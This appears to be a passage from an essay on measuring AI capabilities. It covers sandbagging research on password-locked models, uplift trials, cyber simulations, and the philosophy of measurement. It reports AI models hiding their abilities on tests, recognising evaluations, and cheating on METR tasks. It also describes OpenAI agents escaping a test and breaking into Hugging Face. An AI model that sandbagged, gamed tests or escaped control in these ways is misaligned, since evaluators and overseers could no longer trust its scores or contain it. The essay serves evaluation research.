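If a model scores 20% when locked, 60% with the password and 50% after elicitation, the recovery rate is (50 − 20)/(60 − 20), or 75%. On the Rasch scale, the evaluator would have underestimated the model's ability by 1.8 units before elicitation and by 0.4 after it.

For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, further training on a single correct example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. A multiple-choice test of general knowledge took a few hundred examples. When the examples came from a weaker model and contained many errors, performance stayed well below the true level however many examples the researchers used. Rewarding the model for correct answers without showing it any examples often worked, but it failed on mathematics when the locked model almost never produced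 a correct answer to reward.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute with FAR.AI and Anthropic, made the exercise more adversarial. One team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities, and another team had to identify those two. The second team classified one of the five models correctly at first, and two after it was allowed to train them. Prompting was unreliable, but training on a single correct example of the test task consistently restored full performance in the models that were hiding abilities.

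The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, which is why the team still made mistakes. This is less of a problem for measuring capability than for catching deception, because if one example reliably raises an honest model's score, the first score probably understated what the model could do.

Taylor and colleagues found that training a model on tasks where it was not hiding its ability did not restore its performance on tasks where it was. Greenblatt and colleagues had earlier found something similar: examples from one locked subject unlocked others, but examples from outside the locked range did little. To measure a dangerous capability, evaluators might therefore need a correct demonstration of the dangerous task itself, and for the most advanced abilities there may be nobody who can write one.

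Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, looked for a method that needs no such demonstration. They compared the internal activity of four open models when answering honestly and when told to underperform. They then switched off the attention heads (components that carry information between words) whose connections differed most between the two conditions. In all 16 combinations of model and analysis method, this recovered more accuracy than switching off the same number of heads at random, though the amount recovered varied by model. It lowered accuracy on honest answers by at most 1.25 percentage points. The method also needs a sample of honest behaviour for comparison, which an evaluator may not have when she suspects that a model is hiding something.

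These experiments test the evaluator's elicitation methods more than her scale. In each case, the "true" ability is a score on the same benchmark, so a flaw in the benchmark would affect both the score with the password and the recovered score. To test the scale too, researchers would have to check whether unlocking a model raises its measured ability by the same amount on a quiz as on a simulated attack. Taylor and colleagues used only tasks with clear right answers, and say that hidden abilities may be harder to detect in open-ended tasks.

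### How planted traits differ from natural ones

All of this evidence depends on planted abilities behaving like those models acquire in ordinary training. A password-locked model may follow a simple rule that checks for the password, but Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that a natural failure could depend on context in far more complicated ways. They tested whether the lock was unusually shallow by training models that were locked from the start. Unlocking these took two to four times as many examples as unlocking models that had learned the skill first and the lock later. The number of examples was still small, but the models had only 18 million parameters and the task was a toy.

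Planted traits can also be easy to detect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models trained to have an unusual trait, such as believing false facts about baking cakes. The training left traces in the models' internal activity even on unrelated text. An AI agent that could see these traces was more than twice as good at working out the general purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the models. Mixing ordinary text into the training removed most of the traces, but sometimes weakened the trait. A method that finds planted abilities by looking inside a model may therefore do worse on natural ones.

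The bias can also go the other way. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as one about which cars to buy. The models had kept about 86% of the original model's conversation score, and their written reasoning no longer looked natural. When Wang and colleagues planted the same rules by a gentler method, much of the damage disappeared. One standard tool for reading a model's internal activity did better on the models that had recovered most, so testing it on the damaged models would have made it look worse than it is.

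If deliberately weakening a model's knowledge of chemistry also makes it bad at writing sentences, its score for free answers will fall further than its score for multiple choice. A researcher testing a capability measure might then reject a good measure because the two test designs disagree. She can guard against this by testing unrelated abilities in every design, before and after the change.

Varying the original training data avoids most of these problems, because a model trained on less chemistry text learns less chemistry. It is also much more expensive, because each amount of data tested requires training a new model. The largest models in the filtering experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, and Rathi and Radford studied medicine partly because they could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous capabilities.

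### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Even a measure that follows planted abilities perfectly may not predict what people can do with a model. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory during the summer of 2025. They randomly chose 77 people to have access to leading AI models as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

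The participants had to work out for themselves how to do five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus of a kind that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five people without it (6.6%).

Other results favoured the AI group. For example, 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the others, and the AI group got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

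The same generation of models had done well on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about practical laboratory problems, and its designers reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1%. The participants could use o3, and Hong and colleagues had chosen the models partly for their results on this test and two others. Someone who had seen only those scores might well have expected a novice with o3 to do much better than a novice with a search engine.

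The benchmark could still be a good measure of what a model knows. Experts wrote its questions in technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. The models also made mistakes, often recommending the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. The trial is strong evidence that a high score on a written test doesn't imply high uplift for novices, but much weaker evidence about how much biology the models knew.

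Hong and colleagues' finding of no significant difference also doesn't rule out a real one. They had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the actual rates were so low that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

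To claim that a model is safe in this respect, evaluators need a different kind of test. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing, in which researchers decide before the trial what size of uplift would worry them, then check whether the data rule out an uplift that large. The interval from Hong and colleagues rules out a fivefold uplift on a typical task but not a twofold one, so whether the result is reassuring depends on the size chosen as the limit.

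The trial also can't show how benchmark scores relate to uplift, because participants could use many models at once and switch between them. To measure that, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a weak, medium or strong model and see whether their success rises with the model's score. Even then, the results would soon be out of date. Participants in this trial started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available only in its last few weeks. The models of late 2026 are far more capable. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst case.

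### Programmers at work and an attack on a real company

A METR trial that Becker, Rush and colleagues published in 2025 had a similarly surprising result for software. In it, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and the tasks were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with it. METR's own tests had put the time horizon of one of the main models in the trial at about an hour.

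In February 2026, METR reported on a follow-up trial. Programmers returning from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR considered these figures unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back the tasks they most wanted AI's help with, so the trial probably understated the benefit.

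For cyberattacks, evaluators can run more realistic tests. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Because there were only ten attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network also had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

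Three months later, the OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test broke into Hugging Face. The break-in was much stronger evidence of AI agents' ability to carry out an intrusion than any simulation. If a measure had rated those agents as far from able to break into a company, the incident would have proved it wrong.

The Hugging Face incident can't show that the simulation gives the right number. The agents ran on OpenAI's models, while Mythos Preview is Anthropic's. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, so the incident was also a test of what many agents can do together. Nobody chose Hugging Face to represent typical targets.

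Incidents are weak evidence for checking a measure, because people hear mainly about attacks that succeed and are noticed. An agent that tries to break in and fails may leave no trace, and a model with the same ability but no reason to attack won't cause an incident. The number of opportunities is also unknown. If agents broke in once, their success rate would be about 5% if they had a similar opportunity in 20 test runs, but 0.005% if they had it in 20,000. Developers could supply part of the missing number by recording every run in which agents could have reached an outside system, including those in which they failed or did not try.

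### Predicting an outcome that nobody can stage

Researchers are not allowed to produce the outcomes that matter most, so Hong and colleagues used a safer virus. They also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and they simplified DNA assembly. Evaluators have to extrapolate from the results of such substitute tasks to the dangerous task.

Extrapolation assumes that the relationship between ability, difficulty and success stays the same beyond the tested tasks. Voudouris and colleagues want to borrow a method from engineering that works because the forces that bend a steel bar slightly are the same kind that eventually break it. For an AI system, extrapolation works only if the dangerous task requires no ability that the safe tasks didn't.

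Evaluators can test part of this assumption by treating their hardest safe tasks as if they were forbidden. Suppose a model succeeds at 88% of tasks at difficulty 2, 73% at difficulty 3 and 50% at difficulty 4. The Rasch curve through these results predicts 27% at difficulty 5 and 12% at difficulty 6. The evaluators publish those predictions before running the harder tasks. If the model succeeds at 26% and 11%, they have some reason to trust the curve a little further. If it succeeds at only 5% of the tasks at difficulty 5, those tasks probably require something that the easier ones did not. The evaluators can repeat this with different cut-off points to learn how quickly their errors grow with distance from the cut-off.

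Vaccaro and colleagues also propose a passing mark for their check of whether results on a harmless stand-in predict results on similar tasks. Their example is an R² above 0.25, meaning the predictions account for more than a quarter of the variation in results. That seems too low for a decision about release. If results typically vary by 20 percentage points around their average, predictions that just pass would still typically be wrong by about 17 points.

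Evaluators could also use a whole harmless field, such as brewing, to stand in for the forbidden one. They would predict each model's ability in that field from its results in neighbouring fields, and only then test any model on it. They would need to do this for many fields, because even if the predictions held in all ten fields tested, the true failure rate could be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

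Developers also treat dangerous fields differently from harmless ones during training, and these rehearsals could miss the effect. The filtered models from Rathi and Radford scored normally in biology but at about chance on medical exams. Predicting their medical ability from their biology scores would have given a result that was far too high, which would have exaggerated the danger. If a developer instead trained a model intensively on attacking software, a prediction from its general programming ability could be too low. Evaluators who extrapolate to a forbidden task therefore need to know what the developer added to the training data and what it removed.

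## Objections to treating capability as a measurable quantity

All of these checks depend on the assumption that there is a quantity for the tests to measure. Philosophers and psychologists have argued for a century about when that assumption is justified. Their arguments were mostly about length, temperature and human intelligence, but several of their objections apply to AI systems too.

### Checking a measure without a better one

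An evaluator can't check a cyber measure against a system's true ability, because if she could observe that ability, she wouldn't need the measure. The people who built the first thermometers had the same problem. They inferred temperature from the height of a liquid in a tube, which required a rule for how much the liquid expands as it warms, and nobody could test such a rule without already knowing the temperature. The philosopher Hasok Chang examined this history in a 2004 book, and NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on the book, reproduces many of its figures.

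Thermometers filled with different liquids gave very different readings. When a mercury thermometer read 50°, an alcohol one read 44° and a water one 26°, even though all three were marked 0° at freezing and 100° at boiling. In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to find the best liquid by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions. For a mixture that should have been at 40°, mercury read 38.6°, alcohol 33.7° and water 19.2°, so mercury appeared to be the most accurate. But De Luc had assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. John Dalton rejected that assumption, and nobody could test it without a thermometer they already trusted.

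In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers in a way that needed much less theory, by checking only whether those of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers disagreed. When an air thermometer read 350°, one mercury thermometer read 360.5° and another, made of different glass, read 354°. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3° of each other. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026) points out that this did not prove air thermometers were correct. But nothing can have two temperatures in the same situation, so Regnault could reject an unreliable type of instrument without knowing the correct theory of heat.

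Evaluators can check whether a capability measurement is consistent by building two versions of a test to the same recipe and comparing the results. METR came close to doing this when it replaced its task suite, and some models' time horizons rose sharply while others fell. METR's margins of error are wide, but so far its time horizons seem to depend on which version of the suite is used.

Agreement among tests of one type may also fail to show that they measure capability correctly. Chang considers the possibility that several types of thermometer are each consistent but disagree with one another. Regnault found something similar when a thermometer filled with a different gas read about 3° lower than an air thermometer near 320°. The problem may be worse in AI evaluation. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same format tend to rank models similarly, so ten cyber quizzes could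 agree on one ranking while ten simulated attacks agree on another.

Thermometers also needed fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. The NYU slides list some early choices, including melting butter, the first night frost and the cellars of the Paris Observatory. Even boiling water was unreliable, so a fixed point had to include instructions for producing the phenomenon. In 1812 Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at 100.000° in a metal vessel and 101.232° in a glass one. De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask to get the air out of some water, which then did not boil until 112.2°. Henry Cavendish recommended measuring the steam instead. That worked partly by luck, because ordinary air contains dust, and without dust steam can cool below its usual temperature before it condenses.

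The nearest equivalent in AI is a stored system. An institute could keep copies of several open-weight models, run them in a frozen harness, and require every new cyber test to rank them in their established order. Epoch already fixes its index by two reference systems, but their makers could withdraw access to both. Models trained on known amounts of security text would be better, because researchers would know beforehand what order to expect. Human performance is a weaker candidate, because people differ so much. Random guessing is an unreliable zero point, because on some tests a model that knows nothing can beat it by always picking the longest answer. The harness would need as much attention as Gay-Lussac's vessel, because changing it can change a model's score so much.

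A measure of capability doesn't have to be right the first time. People first judged warmth by touch and accepted early instruments because they mostly agreed with touch, then later used the instruments to correct it. For example, lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to one that has been in cold water, but the instrument shows that the water has one temperature. Chang calls this process, in which each standard builds on an earlier one and may overrule it, epistemic iteration. Evaluators could start from experts' impressions of which models are good at finding flaws, build tests that mostly agree with them, and then use the tests to find the experts' mistakes. The process doesn't seem to be limited to physics, since Chang and Barwich (2015) argue in *Sensory Measurements* that tests of people's sense of smell develop in the same way. Still, it succeeded for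 heat partly because heat behaves consistently enough to measure, and capability may not.

### Whether a capability is more than its test

One objection comes from operationalism, the view that a concept means nothing more than a set of operations, such as the steps for measuring it. The physicist Percy Bridgman set out this view in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927). On a strict reading, cyber ability as measured by a quiz and cyber ability as measured by a simulated attack are two concepts with similar names, so it is confused to ask for the one ability that both tests measure.

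According to Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Bridgman had practical reasons for tying concepts to the methods used to measure them. He produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, at which every existing gauge broke down, so he had to devise one new measure after another. An evaluator whose benchmarks keep saturating is in much the same position. Bridgman's main example was length. We measure a street with a ruler and the distance to the moon by timing a beam of light, and he considered these different concepts. He let them share a name if their results agreed wherever both methods could be used. Evaluators check roughly this when they link an old benchmark to a new one through systems tested on both, so an operationalist could accept much of their work. But Bridgman was reluctant to infer from such agreement that both methods measured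 the same thing.

The obvious objection to defining a capability by a test procedure is that the procedure then can't be wrong. OpenAI's auditors found test cases in SWE-bench Verified that rejected correct solutions. They could call this a flaw only because they were comparing the score with whether the system could program. The philosopher Carl Hempel also objected that concepts would multiply without end. For AI, every new prompt or harness would create a new capability, and no regulator could write a rule that outlasted its test. Bridgman conceded in 1938 that his most famous sentence, which equated a concept with the operations used to measure it, went too far when taken out of context. Later psychologists settled on a milder version, in which a researcher uses several procedures as provisional indicators of whatever she is studying.

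Realists go to the other extreme. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlation is not enough. For example, a system's release date correlates with its ability to carry out cyberattacks, since newer systems tend to be better at them, but improving that ability would not change the release date. Salaudeen and colleagues follow the more common view that validity is a property of the conclusions people draw from a score, and acknowledge that Borsboom and colleagues disagree.

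Researchers can test the causal half of this definition more easily on AI systems than on people, because they can train copies of a model on different amounts of security text and see whether the scores change accordingly. Showing that the attribute exists is harder. The most convincing evidence would be agreement between methods that have little in common. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, gives the example of Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a mole of a substance. Physicists calculated it from the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid, from the charge of the electron, and from the blue of the sky. These calculations relied on different theories, so errors in the theories would be unlikely to produce the same number. Chang concludes from such histories only that good measurements fit with the rest of what we know. Isaac thinks that convergence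 on a precise number also proves that something in the world is stable, even if we later change our description of it.

AI evaluators do not yet have different tests that arrive at the same number. When a quiz and a simulated attack agree, they usually only put the models in a similar order, which is a much weaker form of agreement. *on inventing temperature and the realness of properties*, a post by someone who had joined METR, also warns that two measures may agree because they track different properties that have so far risen together. Agreement is stronger evidence when the instruments differ more and agree over a wider range. The post adds that capability depends on which tasks people care about. Unlike with temperature, it is hard to see what single number could rank two models if one is better at Python and the other at translating Latin.

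A theory that predicts which tasks are difficult would help too. Voudouris and colleagues mention research on working memory, in which people remember a series of items while processing distractors. The theory behind this research predicts that recall will be harder if the distractors are the same items in a different order, and it explains why. This gives psychologists a reason to think that their scores reflect memory in particular, which nobody has for scores on exploit-writing tasks.

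### Correlated scores without a common ability

Correlations between benchmark scores can arise without a general ability, though many people would cite them as evidence of one. Systems that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, as people do on intelligence tests. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) recounts how the psychologist Godfrey Thomson realised as early as 1914 that the intelligence test data did not require a general ability. In his model, the mind consists of many small, unrelated elements, or bonds. Each test draws on a sample of them, and two tests correlate because their samples overlap.

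Suppose that AI systems have 100 unrelated small skills, and that each benchmark uses a random 60 of them. Two benchmarks will share about 36. If each score is the sum of the skills used, the two sets of scores will correlate at 36/60, or 0.6. An analyst would find a strong general factor, even though the example includes no general ability. The expected correlation equals the share of skills that each benchmark uses, so benchmarks that used 64% of them would reproduce the average correlation of 0.64 in Kearns's data.

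More scores of the same kind won't show whether Thomson's model or the general-ability model is right. *Measuring mental capacity* reports that the two are statistically indistinguishable, although they imply radically different things about how the brain works. Critics of Thomson have therefore used other evidence. Some very narrow tests are closely related to the general factor, although on his account they should use few bonds. Brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, although the loss of many bonds should affect performance in general. Removing part of a language model's training text might be the equivalent of brain damage. Rathi and Radford's models, trained on filtered text, lost their medical ability but kept their ability in biology, which counts somewhat against the idea that tests draw on skills at random.

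Abilities could also correlate because they help each other to grow. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, describe the growth of each ability xᵢ with this equation:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here aᵢ sets the speed of growth, Kᵢ is the level the ability would reach alone, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. The sum runs over all the other abilities. Once growth stops, the equation reduces to

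xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

If two abilities each gain half of the other's final level (M = 0.5), a person whose abilities would have reached 10 and 4 separately ends up with 16 and 12. If those separate limits are uncorrelated across people and have equal variance, the final abilities still correlate at 0.8.

Van der Maas and colleagues use lakes to illustrate that a general factor need not have a single cause. Ecologists who score lakes on water quality, plants and animals might find that lakes that do well on one measure do well on the others, and a factor analysis would then produce a general factor. But the ecologists would not look for a single substance that causes it. Training a language model could similarly produce a general factor if learning to read code helps with writing exploits and vice versa.

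Scale is another possible common cause of AI systems' scores, though it is not an ability. Developers who spend more on training get models that are better at nearly everything, and Kearns attributed the general factor largely to model size.

If one ability lies behind both the general scores and the cyber scores, raising it will raise both. But if scale has been raising them separately, a company could change its training and build a medium-sized model trained mostly on hacking, and an index that had tracked cyber ability well for years would miss that model's hacking ability. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden also argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that a factor that explains differences between people need not be a cause at work inside any one of them. To show that it is such a cause, researchers have to model what happens within the individual, perhaps by testing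 a single language model repeatedly as it trains.

An official might reply that a capability index is useful whether or not there is an underlying capability factor. That seems right to me as far as it goes, but an index defended this way needs to be checked again whenever training methods change.

### Order and equal units

Even if a real ability lies behind the scores, it may not be measurable in units. The psychologist Joel Michell argued in 2000 that his fellow psychologists assume that mental attributes are quantities, have never seriously tested the assumption, and use methods that hide the omission. A test may rank people correctly without showing that a one-point gap represents the same difference in ability everywhere on the scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index has this problem, because Ho and colleagues found that a straight line fitted their data about as well as an S-shaped curve,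 but the two space the systems differently.

Length has units because we can lay two rods end to end and compare them with a third. Abilities can't be combined this way, but in 1964 Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed that a quantity can have equal units without it. Their theory of conjoint measurement applies when two things jointly produce a result, such as a system's ability and a task's easiness, and it uses only the order of the results. If ability and easiness add together, that order must obey certain rules. The simplest is that the systems must rank in the same order on every task, and the tasks must rank in the same order of difficulty for every system. Another rule, double cancellation, can be tested only with at least three systems and three tasks.

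| System | Hard task | Medium task | Easy task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| B | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 60% | 85% |

A does better on the medium task than B does on the hard one (30% against 20%), so the step from hard to medium is worth more than the step from A to B. B does better on the easy task than C does on the medium one (70% against 60%), so the step from medium to easy is worth more than the step from B to C. Taken together, the step from hard to easy should be worth more than the step from A to C. In symbols, with a, b and c for the abilities and h, m and e for the easiness of the tasks:

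a + m > b + h and b + e > c + m, so a + e > c + h

The last line comes from adding the first two and cancelling b and m. A must therefore solve a larger share of the easy tasks than C does of the hard ones, and it does, by 50% to 40%. If C had solved 55% of the hard tasks, the systems would still come in the same order at each level of difficulty, but no values for ability and easiness could reproduce the order of all nine results.

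Passing the check does not establish how large the gaps between abilities are. With easiness values of 0, 4 and 8, abilities of 0, 2 and 5 reproduce the order of the whole table, and so do abilities of 0, 3 and 5. C's lead over B is larger than B's lead over A in the first solution and smaller in the second. Evaluators would need many finely spaced tasks to find out which solution is right. They would also need to be sure of the order, and they would need nearly 1,600 attempts at each task to have an 80% chance of telling a success rate of 50% from one of 55%.

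Defenders of psychological measurement reply that the Rasch model already has this additive structure, because the log-odds of success equal ability minus difficulty. If the model fits well, that is some evidence of equal units. This reply is weaker for the two-parameter model behind Epoch's index, where slopes differ between benchmarks. By Epoch's estimates, WeirdML is easier than ARC-AGI for some systems and harder for more capable ones, which violates even the simplest requirement of additivity, that the order of difficulty be the same for every system. The individual tasks might still meet this requirement, but we can't tell from benchmark averages whether they do.

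Many policies can work without equal units on the capability scale. A rule might require safeguards for any system at least as capable as a stored reference model, or allow the release of any system no more capable than one already in public use. Such rules depend only on how systems rank in capability.

Claims about the pace of progress depend on the scale used to measure capability. If the best systems of three successive years score 1, 2 and 4, progress seems to be speeding up. If each score is replaced by its base-2 logarithm, the systems score 0, 1 and 2, and progress seems steady. Both scales put the systems in the same order. The estimate that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before therefore depends on the units of the company's own index. So do forecasts of when a system will cross a threshold, averages over several abilities, and safety margins of a fixed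 number of points. Time horizons avoid part of the problem, since two hours is twice as long as one, but a system with twice the horizon doesn't have twice the ability.

Another option is to give up on units of capability and ask a panel of experts how likely it is that a system has crossed a written threshold. The organiser can break the threshold down into concrete questions, such as whether the system could find an unknown flaw in a certain kind of software within a week, and publish the median and spread of the answers. The result is a probability, which has a well-defined scale. An official learns more from a median of 30%, with answers from 5% to 80%, than from the phrase "cannot rule out".

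An expert panel still needs tests, because its members will base their answers largely on test results. If the threshold is vague, they may be answering different questions. Experts can also all be wrong in the same direction, like the experienced programmers in METR's first trial, who believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The usual way to check forecasters is to see whether the things they call 80% likely turn out to be true about 80% of the time, but few questions about dangerous capabilities ever get a clear answer. Expert panels are probably most useful for combining kinds of evidence that have no common scale, such as a quiz score, an uplift trial and an incident report.

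### When measurement changes the result

Unlike the boiling point of water, an AI system's test results can depend on whether a regulator will see them. Developers can train a system for the tests that matter to them, and some systems can recognise a test and behave differently.

Training towards a measure can improve the underlying capability or only the score, and the two are easy to confuse. A runner who trains for a time trial becomes faster, but a patient who memorises an eye chart sees no better than before. Salaudeen and colleagues call the second effect "teaching to the test" and worry that more training may produce it when a benchmark doesn't capture the capability a developer cares about.

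An evaluator can tell whether a model has gained real ability or only learned the test by using a test design that the developer did not train for. Suppose training on capture-the-flag tasks raises a model's estimated ability on those tasks from 1.0 to 2.0. If its estimate from simulated break-ins also rises, from 1.0 to 1.9, the model has become better at attacking networks, and the official should be more worried, whatever the developer's motive was. If the second estimate rises only to 1.1, the model has mostly learned how capture-the-flag tasks work.

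A model's test scores can also fall while its ability stays the same. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested, rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. These percentages do not show whether the model behaved differently as a result. If it didn't, its scores are as good a guide to its ability as before. But suppose a model can solve 60% of a set of tasks and deliberately solves only half as many when it recognises a test. If its recognition rate rose from 2% to 20.6%, its score would fall from 59.4% to 53.8% with no change in its ability.

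Cheating raises scores instead, and by mid-2026 the effects were much larger. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon differed by a factor of more than 20, depending only on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, their test results became worthless as a measurement, but the break-in showed more about their cyber ability than the test could have.

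Checking whether tests agree doesn't protect against a model that recognises all of them. If it holds back by the same amount on quizzes, capture-the-flag tasks and simulated attacks, the results will agree as well as Regnault's air thermometers did, but they will all be too low. Evaluators therefore have to intervene. They can train the model on a correct example, as in the sandbagging experiments, or give it the same tasks twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once without them. If it succeeds at 40% of the tasks the first time and 58% the second, its ability can't explain the difference, because the model and the tasks are the same. The higher figure is the better estimate of what it can do, though a model that recognised both versions as tests might be able to do more.
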